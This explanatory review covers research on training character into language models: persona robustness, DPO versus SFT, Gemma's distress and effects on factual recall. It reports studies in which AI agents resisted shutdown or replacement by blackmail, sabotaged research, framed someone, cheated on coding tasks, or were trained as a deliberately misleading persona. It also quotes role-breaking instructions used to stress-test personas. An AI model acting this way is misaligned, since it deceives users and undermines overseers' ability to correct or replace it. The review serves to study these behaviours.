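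A model's description of its own character is weak evidence because it matches people's impressions of the model poorly. Maiya and colleagues instead measured which traits a model chose to express. They gave the model a system prompt that named two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without revealing which. The model then replied to an ordinary user's message, and GLM 4.5 Air judged which trait it had picked. From 25,000 such judgements, covering about 150 traits, the researchers calculated an Elo score for each trait, the kind of rating used for chess players.

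After training, the trait scores were much more spread out, so the models had developed stronger preferences. The three models had also become more alike. The average rank correlation between their trait scores, where 1 means an identical order, rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training with the loving constitution.

After training, the models were less inclined toward traits opposed to their persona, even though the constitutions mainly list what the character should be. For example, the loving and flourishing Llamas both moved away from arrogance, while the misaligned one became more argumentative and less remorseful. Anthropic's persona selection model would predict this.

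The convergence figure needs some caution because GLM was both the teacher and the judge for all three students, so they may have converged partly on GLM's version of a loving assistant. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that relying on model-based judges could introduce bias and circularity, and they suggest checking the results with human raters.

### Attempts to break the character

To test whether a persona holds, the researchers asked each model 500 questions, then asked them again with an added instruction to stop role-playing. They used eight such instructions, including "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." They also trained a classifier, a small model that predicts which of the 11 personas produced a response. If the classifier can no longer identify the persona, the model has presumably gone back to being the standard helpful assistant. They scored the classifier by F1, which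 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a persona's responses it identifies with how often it is right when it names that persona.

Personas set only by a system prompt often collapsed under these instructions. Activation steering was much more robust in Llama and Gemma but did poorly in Qwen. The trained models did best on average, and the full method did better than DPO alone.

A second test was less confrontational. The original, untrained model answered a question in its usual manner. The trained model then took over the conversation, and the user wrote "Tell me more". The earlier answer tempts the model to continue in the old style, and the models that had only been through DPO gave in to this more often:

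| F1 on the second turn | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO, then introspective SFT | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The extra stage adds both more training and a different kind of data, including ten-turn conversations, and the researchers didn't test the two separately. So it isn't clear whether the introspection itself helps or whether any further on-model SFT in the persona's voice would help as much.

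Maiya and colleagues also had GLM compare the coherence of responses. It preferred the fully trained models to steered ones in 78% to 94% of comparisons. Steering sometimes made the sarcastic Llama write in capitals and join dozens of words with hyphens. GLM preferred the trained models to system-prompted ones in 89% of comparisons for Llama and 93% for Qwen, but only 56.5% for Gemma, which is close to a tie given the standard error of about 6 points. The researchers had the impression that Gemma exaggerated less than the other two when prompted.

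These comparisons probably overstate the advantage of training somewhat. The steering strengths came from trial and error and ranged from 0.7 for Llama to 525 for Gemma, so better tuning might have improved the steering results. It is also debatable whether a persona should resist the eight instructions. One of them politely asks for a neutral, natural tone, which a user could reasonably want. When a prompted model complies and a trained model keeps joking, the trained model is the one ignoring the instruction. A company needs this resistance if it wants its assistant to stay honest under manipulation, but may not need it for a cheerful support agent.

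### Emails written by an agent

All of these tests took place in chat, the format of the training data. In 2026 a replication tested the released models as agents, covering ten of the personas and leaving out the misaligned one. The models received a long system prompt listing the available tools and a task to complete, and they called tools step by step until they sent an email. The replication then ran the same classifiers on the body of the email to test whether they could identify the persona.

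The replication found F1 scores of 0.86 to 0.94 on ordinary chat answers, close to those in the original work. On the emails, the scores fell to between 0.29 and 0.55, depending on the base model. Guessing among the 11 personas would score about 0.09, so some of the character remained. Models trained only with DPO scored 0.18 to 0.26, so the introspective stage helped here too, even though its training data contained nothing resembling agentic work. The drop in score varied widely between personas.

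The drop might have occurred because the classifiers had learned to recognise personas in chat answers and failed on emails, or because the models sensibly left out their jokes when writing to a third party. A follow-up experiment removed the parts of the system prompt about tools and asked the models only to draft the email. Most of the loss disappeared, so the email format accounts for some of the drop, but working as an agent accounts for more. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and small models may struggle to keep up a persona while managing tools. Whether a frontier assistant would lose as much is unknown.

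### Good behaviour with and without reasons

Anthropic had a similar problem with values instead of tone. It trained Claude 4 to be helpful, honest and harmless mostly on chats. In fictional tests where Claude worked as an agent, it sometimes did things it would have been unlikely to recommend in conversation. In one test, some versions of Claude resorted to blackmail after reading in a company's email that an engineer planned to shut the model down and was having an affair.

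Kutasov and colleagues first generated scenarios much like the tests, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which Claude didn't misbehave, and ran SFT on them. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of misconduct across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

They then generated new responses by giving Claude a system prompt with instructions to think carefully about its role, be open about its uncertainty and respect established rules. They removed this prompt before training. In the earlier responses, Claude had often just ignored the opportunity to misbehave. In the new ones, it declined and discussed why. SFT on the best version of these data cut the rate to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of data brought it to about 1%.

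Three million tokens of chats in which Claude gives ordinary advice had about the same effect as 85 million tokens of scenarios modelled on the tests. In these chats, the user faces a dilemma, such as whether to get round a safety rule that slows down their work, and Claude talks it through with them. The model trained on the chats also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on the test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved more often than later models in situations far from its training.

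The reasons in the better responses may not explain all of the improvement, because those responses differed in other ways too. In the advice dataset, Claude rewrote each response while referring to the relevant part of its constitution. Without this step, the rate of misconduct was 19%, barely lower than with no extra training. The rewriting could have improved the reasoning, the judgement or the general quality of the answers, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

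Kutasov and colleagues also trained a base model, before its chat training, on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories in which an AI behaves well. They then applied SFT on generic chats. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Many of them showed a character coping with everyday difficulties, such as a tense conversation, and narrated its thoughts. In tests on a smaller Claude model, the benefit of such documents also persisted after later reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmlessness and so encouraged similar behavior.

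### Cheese, and what an example is an example of

Documents may help because a set of examples rarely determines what the model should learn. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an experiment that uses training statements such as "I prefer cream cheese over Brie". A person might say this because they like affordable things, American things, or cream cheese itself, and the examples alone don't show which reason applies.

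Li and colleagues wrote two specifications for the model's character. One explained its cheese preferences by a belief that good things should be affordable, and the other by an attachment to America. They generated articles and other documents discussing each specification and trained a copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on each set. This stage, between pretraining and chat training, is called midtraining. They then trained both copies on the same cheese preferences with SFT.

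The two models generalized differently from the same examples. The first preferred the more affordable option in art, transport and fashion, none of which appeared in the cheese data. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese examples showed these values less strongly. The documents provide an interpretation of the examples, and training on the examples seems to make the model act on it.

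Li and colleagues then applied the method to agents that could take harmful action to avoid replacement. With both midtraining and SFT, misconduct fell from 68% to 5% in one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. SFT with written reasoning but no midtraining lowered the rates to 48% and 14%. As the researchers added more SFT examples with reasoning, the second model did almost as well without midtraining. Midtraining on the documents may therefore matter most when such examples are scarce.

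They also compared specifications that only stated five rules with ones that gave reasons. Models trained on the bare rules sometimes reinterpreted a rule to excuse a harmful action. The first Qwen model did this in 20% of cases when trained on the bare rules, 12% when the rules were split into more detailed ones, and 2% when the specification explained the values behind the rules.

### When later training pulls the other way

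Other groups have found these effects easier to undo. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which an AI assigns trading runs to ships' crews. They midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, a model of about 110 billion parameters, on documents about a charter that shares out the work fairly. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter favoured the cheapest crew. In later cases where the charter favoured a more expensive crew, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

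The researchers repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed to choose the cheaper crew against the charter. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. So few examples could have this effect because the other 98% fitted either motive, and only the 164 distinguished between them. They had more influence on the model's choices than 190 million tokens of documents, but in conversation the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

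Rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated were also hard to teach. On two such rules, midtraining raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The gains shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of those rules from the documents, leaving only descriptions. Most of these results come from a single training run per condition in a simple invented world, so the exact percentages are not very reliable.

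Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found the same gap between words and behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B. In Anthropic's experiment with Claude, a prompt that allowed cheating on coding tasks kept the cheating from leading to wider misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny tried to achieve the same effect by training on about 56,000 documents that presented such cheating as useful to developers. The model came to speak well of cheating and defended it in debate, but once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models not trained on the documents. In the same set-up, the prompt did prevent the problem. Documents linking cheating to a particular set of ethical views, a connection the model had no prior opinion about, did shape its behaviour as intended. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more reliably than they can override an existing one. The cheese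 experiment also created a new association.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a largely negative result. OpenAI trained a model the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well, and another copy on documents about AIs that choose badly. The two models differed on multiple-choice questions resembling the documents. After further training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, they did about equally well on average in realistic agent tests, and no better than a model trained on neither set. The documents described isolated choices and didn't explain a particular character, which may be why they had less effect than Anthropic's.

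Later reinforcement learning can also work against character training by rewarding exactly what the character forbids. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) tested this on gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, after thorough character training with documents, SFT and reinforcement learning. The character slowed the learning of one of the two forbidden behaviours tested, but prevented neither. Some of the character survived in areas that the new rewards didn't cover.

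Giving reasons for the constitution's rules made little difference in this experiment. This result may be compatible with Li and colleagues' findings, despite the apparent contradiction. Khursheed and colleagues asked whether reasons protect a character from rewards that conflict with it, while Li and colleagues asked whether reasons help it extend to new situations. Khursheed and colleagues also derived the rules from loyalty to one country, which is an odd foundation for a rule like honesty, and trained only one model on each version of the constitution.

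Reinforcement learning can also shape a model's character. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. Behaviour improved on dozens of benchmarks, including some in fields the training didn't cover, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. The effect was broader than the replication found for DPO and SFT on chats, but the models, traits and tests were all different, so the comparison doesn't prove that reinforcement learning is the better method.

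### Imitation or disposition?

Neither acquiring a character nor imitating one describes the evidence on trained models well. Models have extended a preference for cheap cheese to cheap transport, and turned against arrogance when their constitution prescribed love, which memorising a style wouldn't explain. But trained character has also faded when models started using tools, and reversed after 164 examples, which shouldn't happen to a settled disposition.

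A more modest account is that training changes which character the model plays in situations that resemble the training, and that the model still plays other characters in other situations. Two observations by Kutasov and colleagues support this. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when a test scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution also answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently, and the difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. Apparently a model can know a character well without fully identifying it as its own.

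If this account is right, developers should test a character in the settings where people will use it, since a model's behaviour can change while its statements about its values stay the same. They should also vary the format of the training data. When Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools to their reinforcement learning prompts, the model's behaviour in the agent tests improved faster, even though the tools were of no use for the tasks.

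A persona trained on chats is strongest in chats, where people ask many of their factual questions, so any harm it does to factual knowledge should be easiest to see in replies the model writes itself. Maiya and colleagues report little change in general ability for their benign personas, but they used benchmarks that compare the probabilities of fixed answers, which could miss such harm.

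## When does DPO succeed where supervised fine-tuning fails, and the reverse?

DPO on a few hundred preference pairs made a distressed-sounding model respond calmly, while SFT on calm answers had no effect. But DPO has failed to teach a model to talk like a pirate, which SFT can teach. The most likely explanation is that DPO strengthens behaviour a model already shows some of the time, while SFT can also teach behaviour it almost never shows.

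### Measuring distress in Gemma

Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, sometimes responds to repeated criticism with grovelling apologies, then despair, then rows of crying emojis. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, call such text emotional distress, but leave open whether any internal state lies behind it. To provoke it, they gave nine models tasks that were mostly impossible number puzzles, such as reaching 156 from 4, 6, 25 and 100 without passing through 150. The user rejected every answer, up to seven times, sometimes neutrally and sometimes with insults or sarcasm. In other conversations, the user rejected answers to ordinary questions, such as the capital of France.

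Claude Sonnet 4 picked out the most negative quotation in each response and scored it from 0 to 10 for frustration. The researchers counted scores of 5 or more as high. GPT-5-mini rescored 260 of the responses, and 78% of its scores were within a point of Claude's.

After seven rejections, more than 70% of Gemma 27B's conversations scored as highly frustrated, compared with less than 1% for models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. Two further tests suggest that criticism triggers the distress and that the model's own gloomy replies then make it worse. When the user wrote "Continue" or "Okay" instead of rejecting the answer, frustration stayed flat. When the user did reject the answers but the researchers hid Gemma's earlier replies from it, only about 14% of responses were highly frustrated by the fifth turn, compared with about 80% normally.

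### Reassurance, SFT and DPO

The researchers first tried prompting, telling Gemma before the puzzle that it was naturally calm and adding encouragement to each rejection. In three-turn conversations, this cut mean frustration from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of responses still scored 5 or more for frustration. The researchers concluded that prompting wasn't a robust fix, though they don't report a systematic search for a better prompt.

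Reassurance did produce plenty of calm answers, which they used as training data. They kept conversations in which every response scored 0 or 1, and removed the reassuring text. For SFT, they trained Gemma for two epochs on 650 of these calm responses, mixed with 500 ordinary examples from another model family's training set to protect Gemma's general abilities. For DPO, they paired 280 calm responses with frustrated ones to the same puzzles, all written by Gemma, and trained for one epoch with beta at 0.1. Both methods used LoRA.

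SFT failed to reduce frustration, even on number puzzles like those in the training data. DPO cut the average share of highly frustrated responses from 35% to 0.3%. It also worked on ordinary questions, although its training pairs contained only number puzzles. In a separate test, Claude had up to 20 turns to provoke anger, fear, depression or frustration by any means. After DPO, the model's scores on this test fell to about the level of Llama 70B and Qwen 32B.

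The rejected responses in the pairs were surprisingly mild. Two thirds scored only 3, and just eight scored 7 or more. Because Gemma's own earlier text adds to its distress, discouraging the first signs of frustration may have been enough to prevent the later breakdowns.

### Why SFT on calm answers failed

Soligo and colleagues also tried SFT on a second set of calm responses. For these, Gemma's system prompt described an expert teacher who enjoys explaining why a puzzle is impossible. This version made the model slightly more emotional than before. Both SFT models also wrote much longer answers:

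| | Original | DPO | SFT | SFT, teacher data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length on puzzles | 447 words | 433 words | 836 words | 1,074 words |
| Average length on ordinary questions | 321 words | 342 words | 481 words | 704 words |
| Share of puzzle answers in words, not numbers or symbols | 49% | 50% | 59% | 69% |

The researchers suggest, as a partial explanation, that wordier answers offer more opportunities to express emotion. The calm training examples were shorter than Gemma's usual answers to the same puzzles, but a much larger share of their text was words. SFT apparently taught Gemma to use a larger share of words but not to write shorter answers.

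The scoring method probably adds to the effect, because the judge scores only the most negative quotation in a response. If every hundred words has a 5% chance of containing an outburst, a 447-word answer has about a 20% chance of containing one and a 1,074-word answer about 42%, even though the longer answer is no more emotional per word.

Another possible reason is that chosen responses can still express distress. One with a frustration score of 0 includes "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase" and an admission of struggling. SFT trains the model to produce those words too, whereas in DPO similar apologies in the rejected response largely cancel their effect.

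Calm may also be hard to learn from examples because it is mostly the absence of something. Kutasov and colleagues had a similar problem with transcripts in which Claude merely didn't misbehave, and did much better with responses that explained the refusal. But Gemma's teacher data also showed a positive alternative, cheerful explanation, and produced the worst results of all. The researchers tested only two SFT datasets, on one model with the same settings, so different data or settings might still have worked.

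### Side effects and limits of the DPO fix

A model could seem calmer because it had learned to give up on hard problems. To check, the researchers tested Gemma before and after DPO on competition mathematics (AIME and MATH), graduate-level science questions (GPQA), difficult reasoning tasks (BBH) and TruthfulQA. They found no drop in any score, including on EmoBench, a test of emotional understanding.

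This is good evidence that DPO can change a model's temperament without broad damage. It is weaker evidence about factual recall, because none of the tests resembles TriviaQA. The dataset was also small and consisted of number puzzles, so the model had little opportunity to learn false facts or vague answers from it.

The DPO model could still continue a breakdown that was already under way. The researchers took extremely frustrated responses, cut off the last 200 tokens, paraphrased what remained and had each model finish them. The DPO model's continuations were highly frustrated 38% of the time, less often than the original Gemma's and about as often as the base model's. No model they tested recovered consistently.

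They also checked whether DPO had only hidden the distress. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the last ones most directly control its choice of words. Training only the last 20 layers barely reduced the distress, while training only layers 30 to 35, near the middle, worked almost as well as training all of them. The researchers then converted activations in the middle layers into scores for about 1,200 emotion words. In one frustrated conversation, the original model's anger score averaged 0.6 standard deviations above normal by the end of the first turn. When the DPO model processed the same text, its scores for negative emotions never averaged above 0.2.

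These results suggest that the training changed more than the final wording. But the scores measure how strongly the activations point towards emotion words, and nobody has an independent record of a model's emotions to check the scores against.

Soligo and colleagues would still prefer to fix the earlier training. Base versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo (an open model family from Ai2) expressed broadly similar amounts of distress, so the difference between the finished models seems to arise in post-training. When the models continued a puzzle answer from a neutral opening, the finished Gemma expressed high frustration 6% of the time, compared with 2% for its base version and 0% for the finished Qwen and OLMo. The researchers couldn't find the cause because they had no access to the details of Gemma's post-training. They worry that in a more capable model, training against expressions of distress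 could remove a useful warning sign and leave the underlying problem in place.

### Teaching a model to talk like a pirate

In 2026 another group of researchers informally tried DPO on a style that models rarely use unprompted. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with LoRA on preference pairs in which the chosen answer was in pirate speech and the rejected one was normal. The model didn't learn to talk like a pirate.

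Lowering beta worked better than longer training, a higher learning rate or a variant of DPO that penalises any fall in the chosen response's probability. The model then sometimes talked like a pirate, but it also sometimes filled its answer with repeated asterisks and brackets, both on prompts like those in training and on mathematics problems.

SFT did not have this problem. The same group had several models write pirate answers under a system prompt, then trained each model on its own answers without that prompt. This barely reduced the models' abilities, except on a test of precise instruction-following that directly penalises pirate speech. SFT on a different model's answers often did more harm, particularly to mathematical reasoning.

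Another researcher repeated the DPO experiment and also failed to teach the 30-billion-parameter model the style. The researcher then switched to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and added a line to every training and test prompt asking the model to play a fictional character. This model answered new questions like a pirate about 60% of the time. The added line doesn't mention pirates, but it presumably makes pirate speech much more likely than in an ordinary answer. The larger model may also have helped, and the two effects are hard to separate because both changes were made at once.

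### Amplifying what is already there

The researcher who added the role-play line proposed that DPO works only if the model represents the difference between the two responses as the intended behaviour, and if that behaviour is close enough to what the model already does. Gemma met both conditions. It wrote the calm and the frustrated answers itself, and 65% of its responses scored below 5 even before training.

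The rarer a behaviour is at the start, the more DPO has to raise its odds to make it common. Reducing highly frustrated responses from 35% to 0.3% requires multiplying the odds of a milder response by about 180. If a model talks like a pirate in one ordinary answer in a billion, making it do so half the time requires multiplying the odds by about a billion. With beta at 0.1, these changes correspond to margins of about 0.5 and 2.1, assuming that the whole margin goes into making the behaviour more common.

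That assumption is reasonable for Gemma but poor for pirate speech. Yuan's company-filings experiment illustrates that most of a margin can come from making the rejected responses less likely. When Gemma's frustrated answers lose probability, its milder answers gain it because they are the main alternatives. But the main alternatives to one of Qwen's plain answers are other plain answers, so DPO can reach a low loss on the training pairs without the model ever talking like a pirate. Lowering beta makes DPO keep widening the margin for longer, and some of the probability may end up on junk text.

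A simpler explanation would be that DPO is good at removing behaviour and bad at adding it. The Gemma and pirate results fit both explanations, because DPO removed a common behaviour from Gemma, while the pirate experiments tried to add a rare one. The personas trained by Maiya and colleagues are evidence against the simpler explanation, since their DPO stage added sarcasm and poetry to ordinary assistants. But their loss also included an SFT term, which can teach a rare style directly and may be why their DPO stage worked and the pirate experiments didn't.

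If this explanation is right, a developer can decide which method to start with by sampling a few hundred ordinary answers before training and counting how many show the desired character. If a reasonable share do, the model can supply both sides of the preference pairs. If almost none do, the developer probably needs SFT first.

### Personality traits in BIG5-CHAT

*BIG5-CHAT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT, DPO and prompting on the five traits psychologists most often use to describe personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The researchers generated 100,000 short dialogue responses, half showing a high level of one trait and half a low level. To make the responses resemble human writing, they steered a language model with smaller models trained on Facebook posts by people with known trait scores.

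The researchers then trained the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 Instruct with LoRA. For high extraversion, for example, SFT used the extraverted responses, and DPO used the same responses paired with introverted ones as the rejected responses. The prompt named the trait and its level during and after training. This helped DPO in the same way as the role-play line in the pirate experiment, because Llama can already imitate an extravert on request.

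DPO and SFT performed about equally well on personality questionnaires scored from 1 to 5. On one of them, the 70-billion-parameter model averaged 5.0 for high traits with either method. For low traits, where a lower score is better, it averaged 1.3 after SFT and 1.4 after DPO. A one-line prompt naming the trait produced averages of 5.0 and 1.6, and a prompt listing typical adjectives produced 5.0 and 1.0. Li and colleagues discount the adjective prompt because many of its words also appear in the questionnaires. This objection is fair, but the questionnaires are weak evidence for the trained models too, because they measure how a model describes itself.

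The researchers also had the models respond to new social situations, and a classifier judged which traits the responses showed. DPO did best, while SFT did about as well as prompting. But the correlations between traits in the SFT models were closer to those found in people. This fits the two losses, since SFT trains a model to imitate the examples as they are, while DPO exaggerates the difference between two groups of them.

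The results on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, look alarming for DPO. These are the percentages of correct answers, averaged over the five traits:

| | 70B, high traits | 70B, low traits | 8B, high traits | 8B, low traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait prompt only | 58.4 | 66.5 | 27.3 | 26.9 |
| SFT | 72.6 | 71.7 | 41.9 | 39.7 |
| DPO | 43.6 | 60.4 | 27.8 | 29.5 |

Without any trait prompt or training, the larger model scored 74.5 and the smaller one 51.2. SFT preserved most of the larger model's score, while DPO lost up to 31 points.

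The models probably still have much of the knowledge they seem to have lost. The prompt alone lowered the smaller model's score to near the 25% expected from guessing, and a prompt can't erase anything from the weights. Before fine-tuning and with no trait prompt, the larger model scored only 27% on CommonsenseQA, a five-option test of everyday knowledge. After SFT, it scored 75% to 77%. Short social dialogues can't have taught it that much common sense, so SFT more likely got it to answer in the expected format. DPO may have disrupted this further. It's unclear from the scores how much of the drop on MMLU has the same cause.

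The loss also varied greatly between traits. After DPO, the larger model scored 72.3 with low extraversion and 33.2 with high neuroticism. Li and colleagues relate such differences to human psychology, in which anxiety tends to impair reasoning and conscientiousness tends to help it. But with prompting alone, the same model scored lower when highly conscientious (40.6) than when not (52.8), so a developer can't safely predict a trait's side effects in a model from its effects on people.

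### Adding a trait direction to the DPO margin

Ordinary preference pairs teach whatever distinguishes the chosen responses from the rejected ones, whether or not the developer wants it. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give developers more control by adding a term for one trait to the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(β[…] + λt)

The square brackets contain the same difference between log-ratios as before. The new quantity t is how much more strongly the chosen response expresses the trait than the rejected one. The researchers can measure t with a trait direction, found as in activation steering. λ sets the weight of t.

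If a pair has an ordinary margin of 1 and its chosen response is the more playful one, the push from that pair in plain DPO is proportional to σ(−1), or 0.27. If λt is 1, the push falls to 0.12, because playfulness already accounts for part of the preference, leaving less for the model to learn. If λ is negative, so that λt is −1, the push rises to 0.5. A negative λ therefore makes the model learn more from pairs in which the playful response won and less from pairs in which it lost. The direction is used only during training, so it adds no computation when the model runs.

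Bhalla and colleagues used this approach to make Llama 3.1 8B more playful during DPO on a large public preference dataset. As they increased the weight, playfulness rose steadily, while average performance on a suite of general benchmarks fell roughly in a straight line. Developers can therefore choose how much general ability to give up for a stronger character, but in this experiment they could not make the model more playful without losing some performance. Because playfulness is an added behaviour, the result is further evidence against the idea that DPO can only remove behaviours.

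Changing one trait can also change others. When the researchers tried to reduce one formatting habit, such as bold text, the model often used fewer tables and emojis as well. A direction for warmth could similarly include agreeableness or informality.

The method also depends on what the model and the data already contain. In another experiment, the researchers wanted to teach traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence, some of which the model didn't show by default. They first added examples to its SFT data, because they consider it almost impossible for later training to instil a very rare behaviour without damaging other abilities. They had less success reducing sycophancy, which was already common after SFT, because few of the preference pairs contained clearly sycophantic responses. Increasing the weight on the trait term lowered sycophancy only to about its level before DPO, and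 large weights reduced the benchmark scores.

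## Which cases link this training to worse factual recall?

An experiment that links character training to worse factual recall would have to train a character and then ask the model to state facts in its own words. Apart from the studies of warmth training, the main documented cases do only one of these things. Experiments on character have mostly used tests with fixed answers, while the steepest drops in open-ended recall followed training on medical questions. In a third group of experiments, DPO on general preference data usually caused little loss of factual knowledge. Nearly all the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer.

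### A persona trained to mislead

Maiya and colleagues tested three of their 11 personas on five benchmarks, before and after the full procedure of DPO and introspective SFT. These are the scores on the two benchmarks that bear most on facts:

| Test and model | Original | Flourishing | Loving | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 45.9 | 42.9 | 45.4 | 34.1 |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.7 | 47.9 | 47.4 | 35.6 |
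| TruthfulQA, Gemma 3 4B | 43.9 | 44.5 | 46.6 | 35.8 |
| MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B | 67.4 | 64.1 | 65.3 | 53.9 |
| MMLU, Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.1 | 74.2 | 74.4 | 73.5 |
| MMLU, Gemma 3 4B | 60.6 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 56.8 |

Llama trained on the misaligned persona lost 11.8 points on TruthfulQA and 13.5 on MMLU. The simplest explanation is that the training worked as intended, since the data for this persona contained many subtly wrong answers. Maiya and colleagues also suggest that the decline may be by design.

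A model can choose more wrong answers without much sign of having lost the facts. The misaligned Qwen dropped 19 points on TruthfulQA but less than one on MMLU, where a model that had forgotten a great deal should also do badly. The wrong options in TruthfulQA are popular misconceptions, which a character bent on misleading people would pick. The prompts may also matter, because each MMLU question came after five solved examples, which show the model that it is meant to answer correctly, while the TruthfulQA questions came with none. But solved examples don't fully suppress the persona. The misaligned Llama still fell from 59.2 to 41.9 on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, even with 25 solved examples before each question.

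Llama's result is harder to interpret. The model may have been giving wrong answers as part of the persona, or training on false answers may have damaged its factual knowledge. Telling the model to drop the persona and answer accurately would help distinguish these explanations.

In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning on incorrect advice lowered MMLU scores across subject areas, while fine-tuning for malicious behavior left them almost unchanged. This suggests that wrong answers in the data harm MMLU scores more than a malicious character does. If the same is true of the misaligned Llama, errors in a character dataset are a greater risk to factual recall than the character itself.

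### Two benign personas and Qwen's TruthfulQA score

In Maiya and colleagues' tests, the flourishing and loving versions of Qwen both lost about 7 points on TruthfulQA after character training. That is roughly four times the standard error of the difference, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The paper nevertheless concludes that character training reduced ability only in the misaligned persona. On MMLU, the benign personas did stay close to the original models, with changes between a gain of 0.3 points and a loss of 3.3.

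The lower score is still poor evidence of forgetting. The same two models kept their MMLU scores and gained more than 10 points on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Training on a constitution about love presumably did not improve Qwen's understanding of pronouns. WinoGrande and the test with the lower score both compare the probabilities of fixed answers. The training may have changed how Qwen assigns probabilities to short test answers in general, which would raise one score and lower the other.

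An experiment without character training supports this reading. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran SFT on the same Qwen model with questions from medical entrance exams. The model's TruthfulQA score dropped from 64.8 to 49.0, while its score on the non-medical parts of MMLU rose slightly. A smaller Qwen model lost 13 points on TruthfulQA, but Llama 3.1 8B lost only 1.5. The two teams probably used different scoring rules, since their starting scores for the same Qwen model differ by 10 points. In both experiments, though, Qwen lost far more than Llama. Perhaps Qwen's own post-training had taught it to avoid popular misconceptions, and further training of any kind partly undid that.

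Across the six combinations of model and benign persona, TruthfulQA scores fell by an average of only 2.4 points, and Gemma with the loving persona gained 2.7. The benign personas may also have contributed to lower scores, since a loving assistant could be more inclined to go along with a comforting falsehood.

The small MMLU losses deserve more attention, because at least one of them may well be real. The flourishing Llama lost 3.3 points. The published standard error is above 3 points, but that figure is probably an average of the errors for individual subjects. Sampling error for the whole test should be about 0.4 points, given how many questions it has. Maiya and colleagues tested three personas, which didn't include the sycophantic and impulsive ones that seem more likely to give wrong answers.

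*KARMA* (2026) reports a similar split between TruthfulQA and MMLU after training models for engagement. On its TruthfulQA scale, where scores nearer zero are better, an 8-billion-parameter Llama went from −23.0 to −36.2 after the benign version of the training. Most changes on MMLU were between 0.1 and 1 point. *KARMA* argues that forgetting would have lowered both scores, so something else must explain the loss of truthfulness. That argument is reasonable for Llama but weak for the smallest model tested, which has 70 million parameters and should do no better than guessing on MMLU even before this training.

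The MMLU losses after DPO in BIG5-CHAT were larger than any of these, but there the trait prompt alone had already lowered the scores.

### The alignment tax

Researchers had a name for losses of this kind before anyone studied character training in public. The alignment tax is the general ability a model loses when developers train it to behave as people prefer, and the term goes back to papers from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2021 and 2022. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, turn it into a formula:

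forgetting = average benchmark score before training − average benchmark score after training

A positive number means the model got worse. The average covers general knowledge, instruction-following, reasoning, code and mathematics, so a model can lose facts and still show no tax if it improves elsewhere.

This is roughly what happened to one of the two models in *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a variant of DPO that also tested ordinary DPO. The preference pairs were about general requests rather than a particular character. After ordinary DPO, Mistral 7B fell from 59.7 to 57.4 on MMLU and from 38.8 to 31.8 on GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems. But it rose from 43.0 to 53.1 on TruthfulQA, and its average over six benchmarks went up by about a point, so it had no tax by the formula.

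The other model, Llama 3 8B, hardly changed on the tests where Mistral's scores fell. Its MMLU score went from 65.7 to 66.1 and its GSM8K from 75.7 to 75.4, while its TruthfulQA rose from 51.7 to 56.3. Llama had already been through Meta's full post-training, and its preference pairs consisted of its own responses. Mistral's pairs came from several other models, and its beta was 0.01, a tenth of the usual value. From Ren and Sutherland's analysis, one would expect more damage to Mistral. But the models and the data both differed, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered.

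Liu and colleagues describe the declines on MMLU and GSM8K as a familiar pattern in work on preference training. They also argue that such benchmarks are of limited relevance, since alignment is meant to make responses more helpful and truthful. That argument is weaker for facts than for mathematics puzzles, because a wrong answer to a factual question doesn't help the user.

The GSM8K result is weak evidence about recall because the problems require several steps of arithmetic and almost no outside knowledge. The MMLU loss is more relevant, but it is small.

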